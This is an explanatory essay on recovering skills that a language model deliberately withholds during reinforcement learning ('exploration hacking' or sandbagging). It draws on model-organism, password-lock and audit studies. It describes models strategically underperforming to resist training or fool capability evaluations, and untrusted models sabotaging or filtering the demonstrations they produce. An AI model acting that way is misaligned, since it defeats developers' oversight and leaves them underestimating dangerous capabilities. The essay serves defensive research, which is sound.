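# Using demonstrations and off-policy data to recover behaviour a model deliberately withholds

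## How a model can withhold a skill from reinforcement learning

Large language models often have skills that they do not show by default. Getting a model to show such a skill is called elicitation, and one of the main tools for it is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. RL can only strengthen what the model actually tries. A model that understood it was in training could deliberately avoid using a skill to keep it hidden, and the grader would then have no examples of that skill to reward. The skill would be a withheld behaviour, meaning something a model can do but deliberately does not do in some or all contexts.

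Before developers release a model, they want to know the worst it could do, for instance whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and some now use RL to find out. If the model withholds a skill during that training, they will underestimate what it can do. Developers also want models to do useful work, such as safety research or monitoring other models, and a model with goals of its own might deliberately do that work badly. The obvious workaround is to train the model on examples from humans or other models instead of relying on its own attempts.

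### The parts of a training run

In RL, the model is called a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$. Given the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to everything the model might write or do next. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *trajectory*, $\tau$, is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions (such as running code or searching the web) and the tools' outputs. The *reward*, $R(\tau)$, is the score for that attempt. It often arrives only at the end, for example 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Each step of RL samples some trajectories, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more probable.

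In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies fixed examples, so the model makes no attempts of its own. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the examples. An example in which a human or another model works through a task is called a *demonstration*.

The most important distinction is between on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data, which comes from anywhere else. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that on-policy data is normally preferable because the model is often the easiest source of good examples. AlphaGo, for example, surpassed human Go players by training on games it had generated itself. Relying on on-policy data becomes a problem when the developer no longer trusts the model, because the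 model is producing the data it will be trained on.

### What counts as exploration hacking

In reinforcement learning (RL), "exploration" means trying different actions to see what reward they earn. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during RL to influence the outcome of training. In an example from Redwood Research, a model noticed an unknown security hole in Linux while learning from the Linux source code, and its developers now reward it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model wants to save the hole for later, and reliably remembers that it wants to, it never mentions the hole, so training does effectively nothing to bring out that knowledge.

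Jang and colleagues also give a formal version. Suppose the developer hopes that training will end at one of a set of target policies $\Pi^*$, perhaps all those that score above some threshold. For a prompt $x$, the target trajectories $\mathcal{T}^*(x)$ are those that some target policy would produce with probability at least $\alpha$. A policy outside the target set is exploration hacking if it meets both of these conditions:

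- *Systematic under-sampling.* On a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the policy produces target trajectories with extremely low probability, so the attempts that training draws on almost never include one.
- *Latent capability.* The policy could produce them. Either a prompt with a similar meaning brings them out with a probability well above zero, or a policy with nearly the same weights (within some distance $\delta$) produces them on the original prompts.

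The paper offers the tests for latent capability as heuristics and invites improvements. The informal definition includes intent ("strategically"), but neither condition tests for it. A model with a bad habit of answering poorly when asked one way and well when asked another could satisfy both conditions without planning anything. The weight-distance test also depends heavily on $\delta$. If $\delta$ is large enough, every skill the model could learn counts as a skill it already has. This matters because the proposed remedy is more training, which also moves the weights.

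Exploration hacking is related to sandbagging, a term that *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses for models that strategically underperform on evaluations while keeping the capabilities being measured. A model that fails a chemistry exam on purpose is sandbagging, whereas one that fails practice problems so that training will not improve its chemistry is exploration hacking. The two overlap when developers use RL as part of an evaluation, because a model can then sandbag the evaluation by resisting the training.

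A model can also hack exploration without scoring low. Jang and colleagues distinguish a model that avoids high reward, which leaves the reward curve flat, from one that increases its reward but stops short of its best. The second is harder to spot because the run appears to have worked. They also count as exploration hacking a model that earns full reward while sticking to trajectories that preserve particular values. This case is more about protecting values than hiding a skill, and demonstrations of a skill don't obviously address it.

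RL often fails even when the model isn't deliberately avoiding a skill. Good strategies for a hard task can be difficult to find, and a model that never finds one also has a flat reward curve. The curve alone cannot distinguish this inability from deliberate avoidance, so the definition requires evidence of latent capability from outside the training run.

Redwood Research also distinguishes a model that hides a capability it has from one that deliberately fails to acquire a capability it could have learned. The second model is misbehaving, but it has no finished skill to recover, so demonstrations would have to teach it the skill from scratch.

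### Why on-policy learning stalls

In the simplest form of RL, the average update to the weights for a prompt $x$ is

$$\sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x).$$

The first factor is the probability that the model produces trajectory $\tau$, and the last is the direction in weight space that makes $\tau$ more likely. A trajectory with a probability of one in a million therefore has its contribution to the update reduced by a factor of a million, however good it is. SFT on the same trajectory pushes the weights in the same direction without multiplying by that probability, which is the main reason demonstrations are interesting here.

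Real training works with samples instead of averages, and the effect is starker. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples $N$ trajectories for each prompt and compares them with one another. Each one gets an *advantage*,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

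If a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and all of them fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group gives the model nothing to learn from. The same happens whenever all eight rewards are equal, including when every attempt succeeds or earns the same partial credit. The only term left in the GRPO objective is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. If that reference is the model as it was before the run, the penalty keeps the model withholding the skill.

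If one of the eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The update then strongly reinforces the successful attempt. GRPO can therefore learn from a rare success, as long as the group contains one.

Whether it sees one is a matter of arithmetic. Say a run uses 10,000 prompts with 8 attempts each, or 80,000 attempts. This is a realistic size: in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how models in RL learn to exploit flaws in an automated judge, 4,000 samples come to about 5% of the responses in one GRPO run, which also makes about 80,000. If the withheld behaviour has a probability of one in a million on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it appears even once in the whole run is

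$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{80{,}000} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 7.7%. The chance depends steeply on how thorough the withholding is:

| Probability per attempt | Expected appearances in 80,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

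A model that slips and shows the withheld skill once in a thousand attempts will do so about 80 times in 80,000 attempts, which gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce. If it slips once in a million, the developer would need about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the skill at least once, and a single success would affect only one group of attempts among hundreds of thousands. Sampling more therefore works reasonably well when the withholding is careless, but poorly when it is careful.

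The table uses a fixed probability, which overstates how easily a model can withhold a skill. Each update changes the policy, and updates towards a mediocre action can raise the probability of a similar but better one. Redwood Research concludes that exploration hacking is easiest when the model can already identify which actions would earn high reward, and when those actions are so unlike the poor ones that random sampling doesn't produce them. Withholding is harder if either condition is missing. For example, a model that can't tell which actions the grader rewards may take one by mistake.

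Finer grading helps for a related reason. Suppose the grader counts how many of ten tests a program passes, and eight deliberately bad programs pass 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The program that passed three tests gets an advantage of +2 and the one that passed a single test gets −2, so training pushes the model toward the first and away from the second. A pass-or-fail grader would have scored all eight at 0, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

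Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, has the same limitation as GRPO. PPO scores attempts using a separately trained network that predicts how much reward to expect. Jang and colleagues note that PPO also needs exploration, because it cannot move towards a better trajectory that the policy never produces, however accurate the predictions are.

### Models that resisted and models that did not

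Until recently this argument was only theoretical. Jang and colleagues tested it with *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a problem so they can try out remedies. They trained each one from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to hold back on some kind of task, then used GRPO to try to recover the skill. They measured recovery against the *ceiling*, the performance a model is known to reach when it is not withholding.

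The results varied between organisms. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing efficient code for graphics processors, one organism stayed well below the original model's level for more than 500 training steps, while another returned to that level within 100. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, one organism's score rose from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to over 50%, while another's stayed flat throughout.

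The most informative model organisms withheld the skill only in some contexts. On BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of test cases. The organism passed about 20% in contexts where it was withholding and matched the original model elsewhere, which is good evidence that it still had the skill. Under RL, one version's score then stayed flat, while another's rose to two or three times its starting level.

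In a version of the biology test with a search tool, the model's accuracy rose in ordinary contexts but fell in the ones where it withheld its skill, even though accuracy carried most of the reward. It did learn to use the tool more often, which also earned reward, so someone watching the overall reward might have missed the drop in accuracy.

These experiments show that a language model can keep a skill hidden through a real RL run, but they give little evidence of how often that would happen. Jang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to resist RL, and report that this took careful design and many iterations. They used one model family and one implementation of GRPO, and acknowledge that stronger or more varied RL might have recovered more. They also found that RL was harder to resist on tasks with several test cases per problem than on multiple-choice questions, as expected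 given that GRPO gets no training signal when all the sampled answers to a problem earn equal rewards. RL had largely recovered the skills of earlier password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. SFT on good examples quickly restored performance in the new model organisms, including one that RL had failed to improve.

### Would current models do this unprompted?

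Jang and colleagues break exploration hacking into five abilities and dispositions, each of which depends on the one before. The model must know that it is in RL training, tend to reason strategically about that, be able to work out a plan, act on the plan, and keep doing so under the pressure of training. The team used the model organisms to study the last of these, and studied the middle three by auditing existing frontier models without actually training them.

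In one set of tests, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) contained varying amounts of information. When models were told only that they were in RL training, exploration hacking was rare and they mostly answered honestly. When they held back on dangerous biology questions, it was mostly because they thought the answers were harmful, which is a different motive. With the most information, some models' accuracy fell sharply, by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that prompt also included a plan for underperforming, so these figures partly measure willingness to follow a suggestion.

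In the other set, the system prompt was neutral and the models came across the information in files while they worked. Each condition had 240 trials, 20 for each of 12 models. The judge, itself a language model, classed 56 trials (23.3%) as exploration hacking when the files were most informative and 43 (17.9%) when they were least informative. So models don't explore-hack spontaneously, but they may do it without being prompted if the training environment contains documents about the training, as a realistic one may well do.

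Still, a rate of 18% is far too low to stall a run. If a model held back on 18% of its attempts, independently each time, it would hold back on all eight attempts in about one GRPO group in a million. The 17.9% is pooled across models, and a few models account for much of it, so a particular model's rate could be much higher. Many models in the audit reasoned about their training and then did the task properly anyway. Jang and colleagues think these models lack the willingness to act on that reasoning, and in the lay summary of *Exploration Hacking* they describe the result as "a real but currently manageable risk".

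Evidence on the frontier models released since that audit is less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no instances of sandbagging. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns ordinary work, where a model has less reason to hide a skill than it would during training. Anthropic's later experience is also a reason to be cautious about clean audits. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, written after the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as what it later found. Withholding could be even harder to detect, because a model that hides a skill well looks the same as one that lacks it.

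## Where the demonstrations come from

A developer who suspects a model of withholding a skill doesn't have to prove it before training on demonstrations, but someone or something has to produce them. The producer could be a human expert, an older or smaller model that the developer trusts, the same model in a context where it cooperates, or a group of models that pool their best attempts. Roughly, they compare like this:

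| Source | Cost | Quality | Resemblance to the trained model's own output | Can the developer trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Often hundreds of dollars per example | Up to expert level | Low | Yes, apart from honest mistakes |
| Trusted model | Computing time, including failed attempts | Limited by the weaker model | Moderate | Yes, if the filter is sound too |
| Same model, cooperating | Computing time | Up to the ceiling | Very high | Only as far as the cooperation is real |
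| Pool of models | Computing time for every model | The best that any of them shows | Varies | Not if the models themselves are untrusted |

A model tends to learn less well from text that doesn't resemble its own. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured this resemblance as the probability a model gives to the tokens of each example. Lightly edited versions of the model's own attempts were the most probable, followed by its own full rewrites, text from another reasoning model, and finally reference solutions written by humans or a stronger model.

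### Human experts

Experts make mistakes, but they don't make them deliberately to hide what the model can do. The main obstacle to using experts is cost. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, the average task takes an expert 8.6 hours and is worth $391. That value is the expert's time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage (*Joules-to-GDP*, 2026), so the figure excludes recruitment, checking and any premium for rare skills. Half the tasks are worth less than about $150, while the most expensive is worth more than $32,000. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) say in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that a single expert solution to a very hard mathematics problem could cost $1,000 or more.

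Money spent on demonstrations usually buys a finished product, such as a program or a proof. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in text before answering, also need examples of the reasoning that leads to it. Humans find these long reasoning traces hard to write because they don't write down most of their thinking, and they usually tidy up what they do write once they know the answer.

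In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in detail, then revised the solutions three times. The revisions added false starts and simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that didn't yet reason at length, on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. It solved between 3.9% and 5.5%, and no revision beat the first version. When fine-tuned on 50 traces from a reasoning model, it solved 19.3%.

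Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style between the people who wrote the demonstrations contributed to the problem. They were also teaching a model to reason at length, which is harder than getting a model that already does so to stop holding back. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, agrees that long traces seem very hard for humans to construct, but says it is unclear how good human examples would need to be to force exploration.

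The developer could instead have the trained model fill in the missing reasoning. Mendes and colleagues gave the expert's solution to a copy of the model, then used the copy to guide the model in writing a detailed version in its own style. The model proposed each token, and the copy replaced any token to which it assigned too low a probability given the solution. Training on these versions improved performance, whereas direct imitation of the experts had reduced it. The method used fewer than 1,000 expert solutions and a training objective that discouraged unjustified leaps to a known result.

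Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, did something similar with experts that give no explanations, such as poker-solving programs. Their model wrote several candidate explanations for each expert action, and they kept those that made the model more likely to choose that action. Choosing explanations at random instead removed the benefit.

Both methods assume the model performs as well as it can. A model deliberately hiding a skill could write poor explanations, or skew the probabilities used to select which ones to keep. A trusted model could write the explanations instead, but they would look less like the trained model's own reasoning.

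### Edits, feedback and planted flaws

Greenblatt proposes methods that take less human effort, for cases where writing a full example is impractical. One is the *trajectory edit*, in which a human changes a small part of what the model did and the developer trains the model to imitate the change. In a coding task, the model might investigate a bug competently and then deliberately choose a fix that will fail. The human replaces only the fix. Most of the text is still the model's own, so the example takes little effort to produce and stays close to what the model would normally write.

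Yang, Bai and colleagues tested this kind of editing on ordinary failures. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its own failed attempts at maths problems along with reference solutions, and had it find the first wrong step and write a replacement. The model had previously failed all 128 attempts at each of the 334 problems. When it continued from the replacement step, it solved 80 of them at least once in 32 tries, compared with 29 when it continued from its original mistake. It solved 47 when the edits were written without a reference solution, and 101 when a larger model from the same family wrote them.

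Training worked best when the model imitated the attempt up to the mistake, plus the replacement step, and nothing after that. A model trained this way solved 202 of 235 problems, while one whose training examples also included the rest of the successful solution solved 111. The team had expected this because they thought copying a complete ending would narrow what the model later explores.

This recipe needs two changes for a model that fails on purpose. A human or trusted model should write the edits, since the suspect model could "correct" a harmless step and leave the real problem in place. Someone also needs to check the part of the attempt that comes before the edit. If the attempt opens with a plan to underperform, training the model to imitate that opening teaches it to make the same plan, so the edit has to start there.

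A single edit may not be enough either, because the model could go back to underperforming a few steps later. Repeated editing could help. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks an instruction, fixes it, and repeats until the whole trace complies. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to grade answers, includes a useful filtering step, keeping only revised attempts that reach the right result. It mixes these with attempts that were right from the start so that the model doesn't get worse at what it already did well.

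Greenblatt's other suggestion for long tasks is *granular feedback*, in which a human judges whether the model did each subtask well. Suppose a task has ten parts and the model does nine properly but always spoils the last. The developer can see from the scores which part is the problem. But if the model never does the tenth part well, someone still has to demonstrate it, which is a limit that edits don't have. Redwood Research notes that a trusted model might handle some subtasks, and that humans could supply examples of how to divide the work.

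Developers can use planted flaws to train critics, which are models that look for problems in other models' work. A critic could withhold its skill by never mentioning the most serious problems. This is hard to detect when nobody knows what the problems are, so a person inserts a flaw, perhaps by removing a security check from a working program. The developer then knows what a good critique should include and can train the critic to include it. This takes relatively little work, since planting a bug is usually much easier than finding one.

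In a debate between two models about whether some action was good, the flaw could be planted in the action or in the other debater's argument. Greenblatt warns that planted flaws won't necessarily bring out critiques that no human could have thought of. A critic might also learn to report only flaws that look planted, so planted flaws should resemble real mistakes as closely as possible.

### Trusted models

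A trusted model is one that the developer judges unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is too weak to do so effectively. It can produce thousands of examples using only computing time. These will often be worse than the best the untrusted model could produce, but the developer can improve them by sampling many attempts and keeping the good ones. If a small model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, it has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Redwood Research suggests training the untrusted model on the best attempts. Where these are better than the outputs the untrusted model currently gives, the training puts some pressure on it to stop withholding.

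The filter matters as much as the model. Du and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each of their 50 problems from a small model that didn't reason at length. Of those 51,200 attempts, 4,953 had the right answer and a suitable length. Training on them brought the base model to 11.5%, well above its result with human solutions but far below its result with the 50 traces from a reasoning model. This filtering also favours easy problems, because the small model solves them more often.

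A right answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, either. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), correct reasoning traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, so filtering examples by their answers alone is a poor check on the reasoning. How much this matters depends on what the examples are for. Du and colleagues found that 50 reasoning-model traces ending in wrong answers taught long reasoning about as well as 50 ending in right ones. Errors in the examples are likely to do more damage in code or security work, where small details can determine whether something works.

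### The same model in a cooperative context

Some models withhold a skill only in certain situations, as Jang and colleagues' programming organism did. A developer who finds a context where the model cooperates can collect its work there and train it to behave the same way elsewhere. These examples are inexpensive, match the model's own style and can be as good as its best work. They come from the same model that is being trained, but it would almost never have produced them in the context where it withholds the skill, so they give training the examples of that skill that RL lacked.

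The difficulty is finding a context in which the model doesn't withhold the behaviour. To detect withholding, Greenblatt suggests checking whether performance changes when safety research is presented as research on making models more capable, or the reverse. If the model does better under one description, its work under that description could also serve as demonstrations.

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer may not need the extra training, since the model's performance in the cooperative context already shows that it has the skill. But the model might cooperate only partially, doing decent work in that context while never showing its best work in any context, and its examples would give no sign of this.

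### Pooling attempts across models

Greenblatt also proposes running several models on the same tasks and training all of them on the best attempts that any of them makes. A skill would then stay hidden only if every model withheld it. If five models each had a 50% chance of withholding it, and their choices were independent, all five would withhold it about 3% of the time. A slip by one model could also make the others less inclined to withhold in general.

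The weak point in that calculation is its assumption that the models are independent, because models that learned from similar data may well recognise the same things as worth hiding. Redwood Research expects pooling to help most when there are many ways to underperform, since the models would have to coordinate on one, and much less when it is obvious to all of them which actions to avoid. The variety of the pool therefore matters more than its size. Five copies of a model with different prompts are cheap to run, but they are more likely to hide the same thing than five models from different developers.

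### When an untrusted model writes or filters the examples

Pooling and self-generated examples both put untrusted text into the training data. The simplest sabotage is to write examples that look competent but leave out the skill. The developer trains on them, sees no improvement and wrongly concludes that the model lacks the skill.

A more sophisticated model could try to change behaviour the developer isn't measuring. If it knows its outputs will become training data, it can give correct answers with reasoning that encourages a different behaviour in some other setting. The examples pass a check on their answers, and may pass a check on their reasoning if the checker doesn't know what to look for. The trained model then improves on the target task but behaves worse in the other setting.

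Traits can also pass between models without any visible message. In the original experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, a model prompted to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights, but the more recent *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it without LoRA, and between models that differed in size and architecture. Taking demonstrations from a different model family therefore looks like weaker protection than it once did. But a strategy of hiding skills is much more complex than a preference for an animal, so it isn't clear that it would spread in the same way.

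An untrusted model can do harm by filtering demonstrations, even if it writes none of them. Suppose 500 of 5,000 examples show the withheld skill. If the model rejects those 500, the remaining 4,500 will be good examples that don't teach the skill, and a developer who inspects only the accepted ones will find nothing wrong. Automatic tests written by a human or a trusted model are safer where the task allows them. Otherwise, someone should read a random sample of the rejected examples as well.

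### A worked choice

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the wage and task costs. A developer suspects that a reasoning model is withholding its skill at a coding task. The developer has 50 expert solutions, 5,000 solutions from a smaller trusted model that passed human-written tests, and no human reasoning traces.

Mixing everything together would be a poor choice because the 50 expert solutions would make up only 1% of the data, and the model could learn to work at the smaller model's level. The expert solutions are also not enough on their own, since they cover few situations and contain no reasoning.

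A better plan is to use the two sets for different purposes. The developer first trains the model on the smaller model's 5,000 solutions, to break its habit of failing across a wide range of problems. Before doing so, the developer should count how many distinct problems these solutions cover, since most of them may be to a few easy problems. The expert solutions are most valuable on problems the smaller model couldn't solve.

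The developer then sets aside ten expert solutions for checking and uses the other 40 as references for trajectory edits. It collects eight failed attempts at each of those 40 problems. A programmer compares each attempt with the expert's solution and rewrites the first bad step. If an edit takes 15 minutes, the 320 edits take 80 hours and cost $3,600 at about $45 an hour, the average rate implied by the *GDPval* figures. At *GDPval*'s average, 320 new expert solutions would cost about $125,000. The edits also make up for some of the missing reasoning traces, because each shows the model a better step in the middle of its own reasoning.

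## Fine-tuning on good demonstrations

Once a developer has good demonstrations, the simplest way to use them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the model on the demonstrations instead of its own attempts at the task, so the model can't avoid the training by holding back.

### Why imitation reaches what RL misses

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ with $T$ tokens, SFT adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

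$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the demonstration before token $t$. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while a token at one in a million adds about 13.8. The largest corrections therefore fall where the demonstration departs from what the model would have written.

The difference from RL is easiest to see with a single choice, such as whether to use a known security hole or try something useless. The model gives each option $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $p$ be the probability of option $a$, the one that uses the withheld skill. Imitation increases $\log p$, so its push on the logit of $a$ is

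$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_a} = 1 - p.$$

RL increases the expected reward. If option $a$ earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected reward is simply $p$, and the push is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_a} = p(1 - p).$$

When $p$ is one in a million, the push is almost exactly 1 under imitation and about 0.000001 under RL. The RL figure is an average, and nearly every individual update contains no push.

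The gap matters even more over a whole run. Suppose there are only two options, and each training step moves the logit of $a$ by exactly the push. The number of steps needed to bring $p$ up to one half is then roughly:

| Starting probability | Steps under imitation | Steps under RL, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 1,000,000 |

Imitation time grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, while RL time grows with $1/p$. If a model withholds more thoroughly, so that $p$ is a thousand times smaller, imitation takes about seven more steps and RL takes almost a million more. GRPO's rescaling of rewards helps a little. It gives a lone success in eight attempts an advantage of about 2.6, which reduces the extra RL steps to about 380,000.

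*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a more general version of the RL half of this argument. For any prompt, the expected update shrinks towards zero when the rewards of the model's attempts barely vary, even if those rewards are far below the best possible. The paper studies ordinary training, without deliberate withholding, and finds that a short round of SFT on as few as 1% of the prompts can overcome the problem. The two-option example suggests why so little SFT could be enough. About nine imitation steps raise $p$ from one in a million to one in a hundred, and RL then needs only about 108 more steps to reach one half.

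The analysis so far treats the logits as if training could change them directly, but training actually changes weights that all prompts share. The developer also cares about problems that aren't among the demonstrations. A model could in principle memorise the demonstrations and keep withholding on other problems, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

### Password-locked models

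Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. To create models with a hidden skill of known size, they trained each one on two sets of examples, teaching it to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, for example, they trained Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the poor programs of the much smaller Pythia-1B when prompted without the password.

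The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In the weak set, 80% of the prompts contained a wrong password, so the model had to respond to this particular sentence rather than to any odd addition. The locked model's score with the password was the ceiling. The team tried to reach it by fine-tuning the model without the password, on problems they had not used to lock it.

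They used four main tasks:

- *Programming*, with 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve.
- *Mathematics*, with 12,500 competition-style problems.
- *Code critiques*, in which the model explains what is wrong with a faulty program.
- *MMLU*, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

The demonstrations were off-policy. They were GPT-4's answers for programming and mathematics, reference explanations for the critiques, and the correct letters for MMLU.

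On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One demonstration is too little to teach a skill like programming, so the training must have moved the model from one behaviour it already had to another, which is what a developer would hope for when a model withholds a skill.

Fine-tuning on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full written response and is easier to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, and a model can memorise a handful of letters without changing how it answers other questions.

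Performance on code critique recovered quickly but stopped well below the ceiling. This was probably because the team had used a form of RL to make the strong critic better than its reference critiques, so imitating those critiques could not fully restore performance. When the team used the strong critic's own output as demonstrations, the model came very close to the ceiling. SFT worked in both cases, but the quality of the demonstrations limited how much performance it could recover.

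Using "a single demonstration" involves more training than the phrase suggests, because the model trained on the same example hundreds of times. The team also chose the number of passes that scored best on the test problems, which probably inflates the results slightly.

In one variant, the lock was the format of the problem instead of a password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions restored its performance, although the training that locked the model had included no correct solutions in that format. In the main experiments, performance also often recovered in subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover.

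### Models that had resisted RL

RL could often unlock these password-locked models too, so they don't show that demonstrations succeed where RL fails. Jang and colleagues' model organisms are a better test, because RL had failed to bring out the hidden skills in several of them.

One was the biology model with a search tool, which withheld its knowledge whenever the tag "[eval]" came before the question. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,560 examples of good tool use, a random half of which had the tag. After 10 training steps, accuracy on tagged questions had risen from 80.0% to 98.0%, matching an ordinary model trained with RL. On a separate virology test, it returned to the original model's level within 60 steps.

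This model already answered 80% of the tagged questions correctly before SFT, so SFT only had to close a gap of 18 percentage points. The coding organism had a larger gap of about 45 points. The team trained it on quality-filtered solutions from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. A weakly locked version recovered in about 80 steps, and the strongly locked version, whose score had stayed flat under RL, took about 100. Both reached the level they showed in contexts where they had never withheld anything, and their performance in those contexts stayed stable.

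Jang and colleagues call this a "sense check" and point out that full examples of good behaviour may not be available in the situations they worry about. They also call the quick recovery encouraging but expected. That seems right in practical terms, because a developer with thousands of good biology traces has already solved the hardest part of the problem. The result is more interesting as evidence about why RL failed. If these models had been resistant to training in general, SFT should have struggled too. It didn't, which supports the explanation that RL failed because it lacked successful attempts to reinforce.

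### Where fine-tuning recovered much less

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) repeated the password-lock test on eleven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. SFT recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. (A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model outscored the locked model with its password.) Model size made no obvious difference, and the largest model recovered in full.

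The same team then built a harder lock using circuit-breaking, following a design from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark of elicitation methods. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal activity, as well as its output, to differ when the password is absent. SFT recovered at most 19% of the gap, even though the model still had the skill: with the password, it scored within 4 percentage points of the original. The test used one small model, but it is a clear case of correct examples failing to recover most of a skill the model still had.

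A model wouldn't necessarily come to hide a skill in this way by itself. Circuit-breaking is a deliberate defence, and the more obvious worry is that a developer could use it to hide a dangerous capability from an outside auditor. Even so, circuit-breaking shows that a model can have a skill that fine-tuning on good answers may not reveal.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got poor results from fine-tuning two versions of Mistral, another open model, that had plain password locks. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions reached only 28% and 18% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and 39% and 21% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to a correct answer gave 57% and 50% without any training.

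The number of examples may explain much of this. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments. If they used as few here, the result fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice tasks need hundreds. The examples were still useful, since both models reached about 52% when the team used the same number of demonstrations to train only adjustments to selected attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text). However, the team chose these heads by comparing the model's internal activity with and without the committing phrase, which gave the method information that ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

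The two teams also disagree about which lock is harder to remove. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, SFT did better on the circuit-broken models than on the plain password locks, with accuracies from 29% to 58%. The type of lock is evidently a poor guide to how easily it can be removed, and poor results after fine-tuning on a few multiple-choice answers are very weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

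### Are model organisms too easy to unlock?

Researchers usually trained these models to withhold in a short run that taught one rule about one kind of task. For instance, the password locks of Le and colleagues were LoRA adapters trained for three epochs on 160 to 240 questions. A second short run that trains the opposite behaviour might simply undo the first. The habit could be much harder to remove from a model that developed it over long and varied training.

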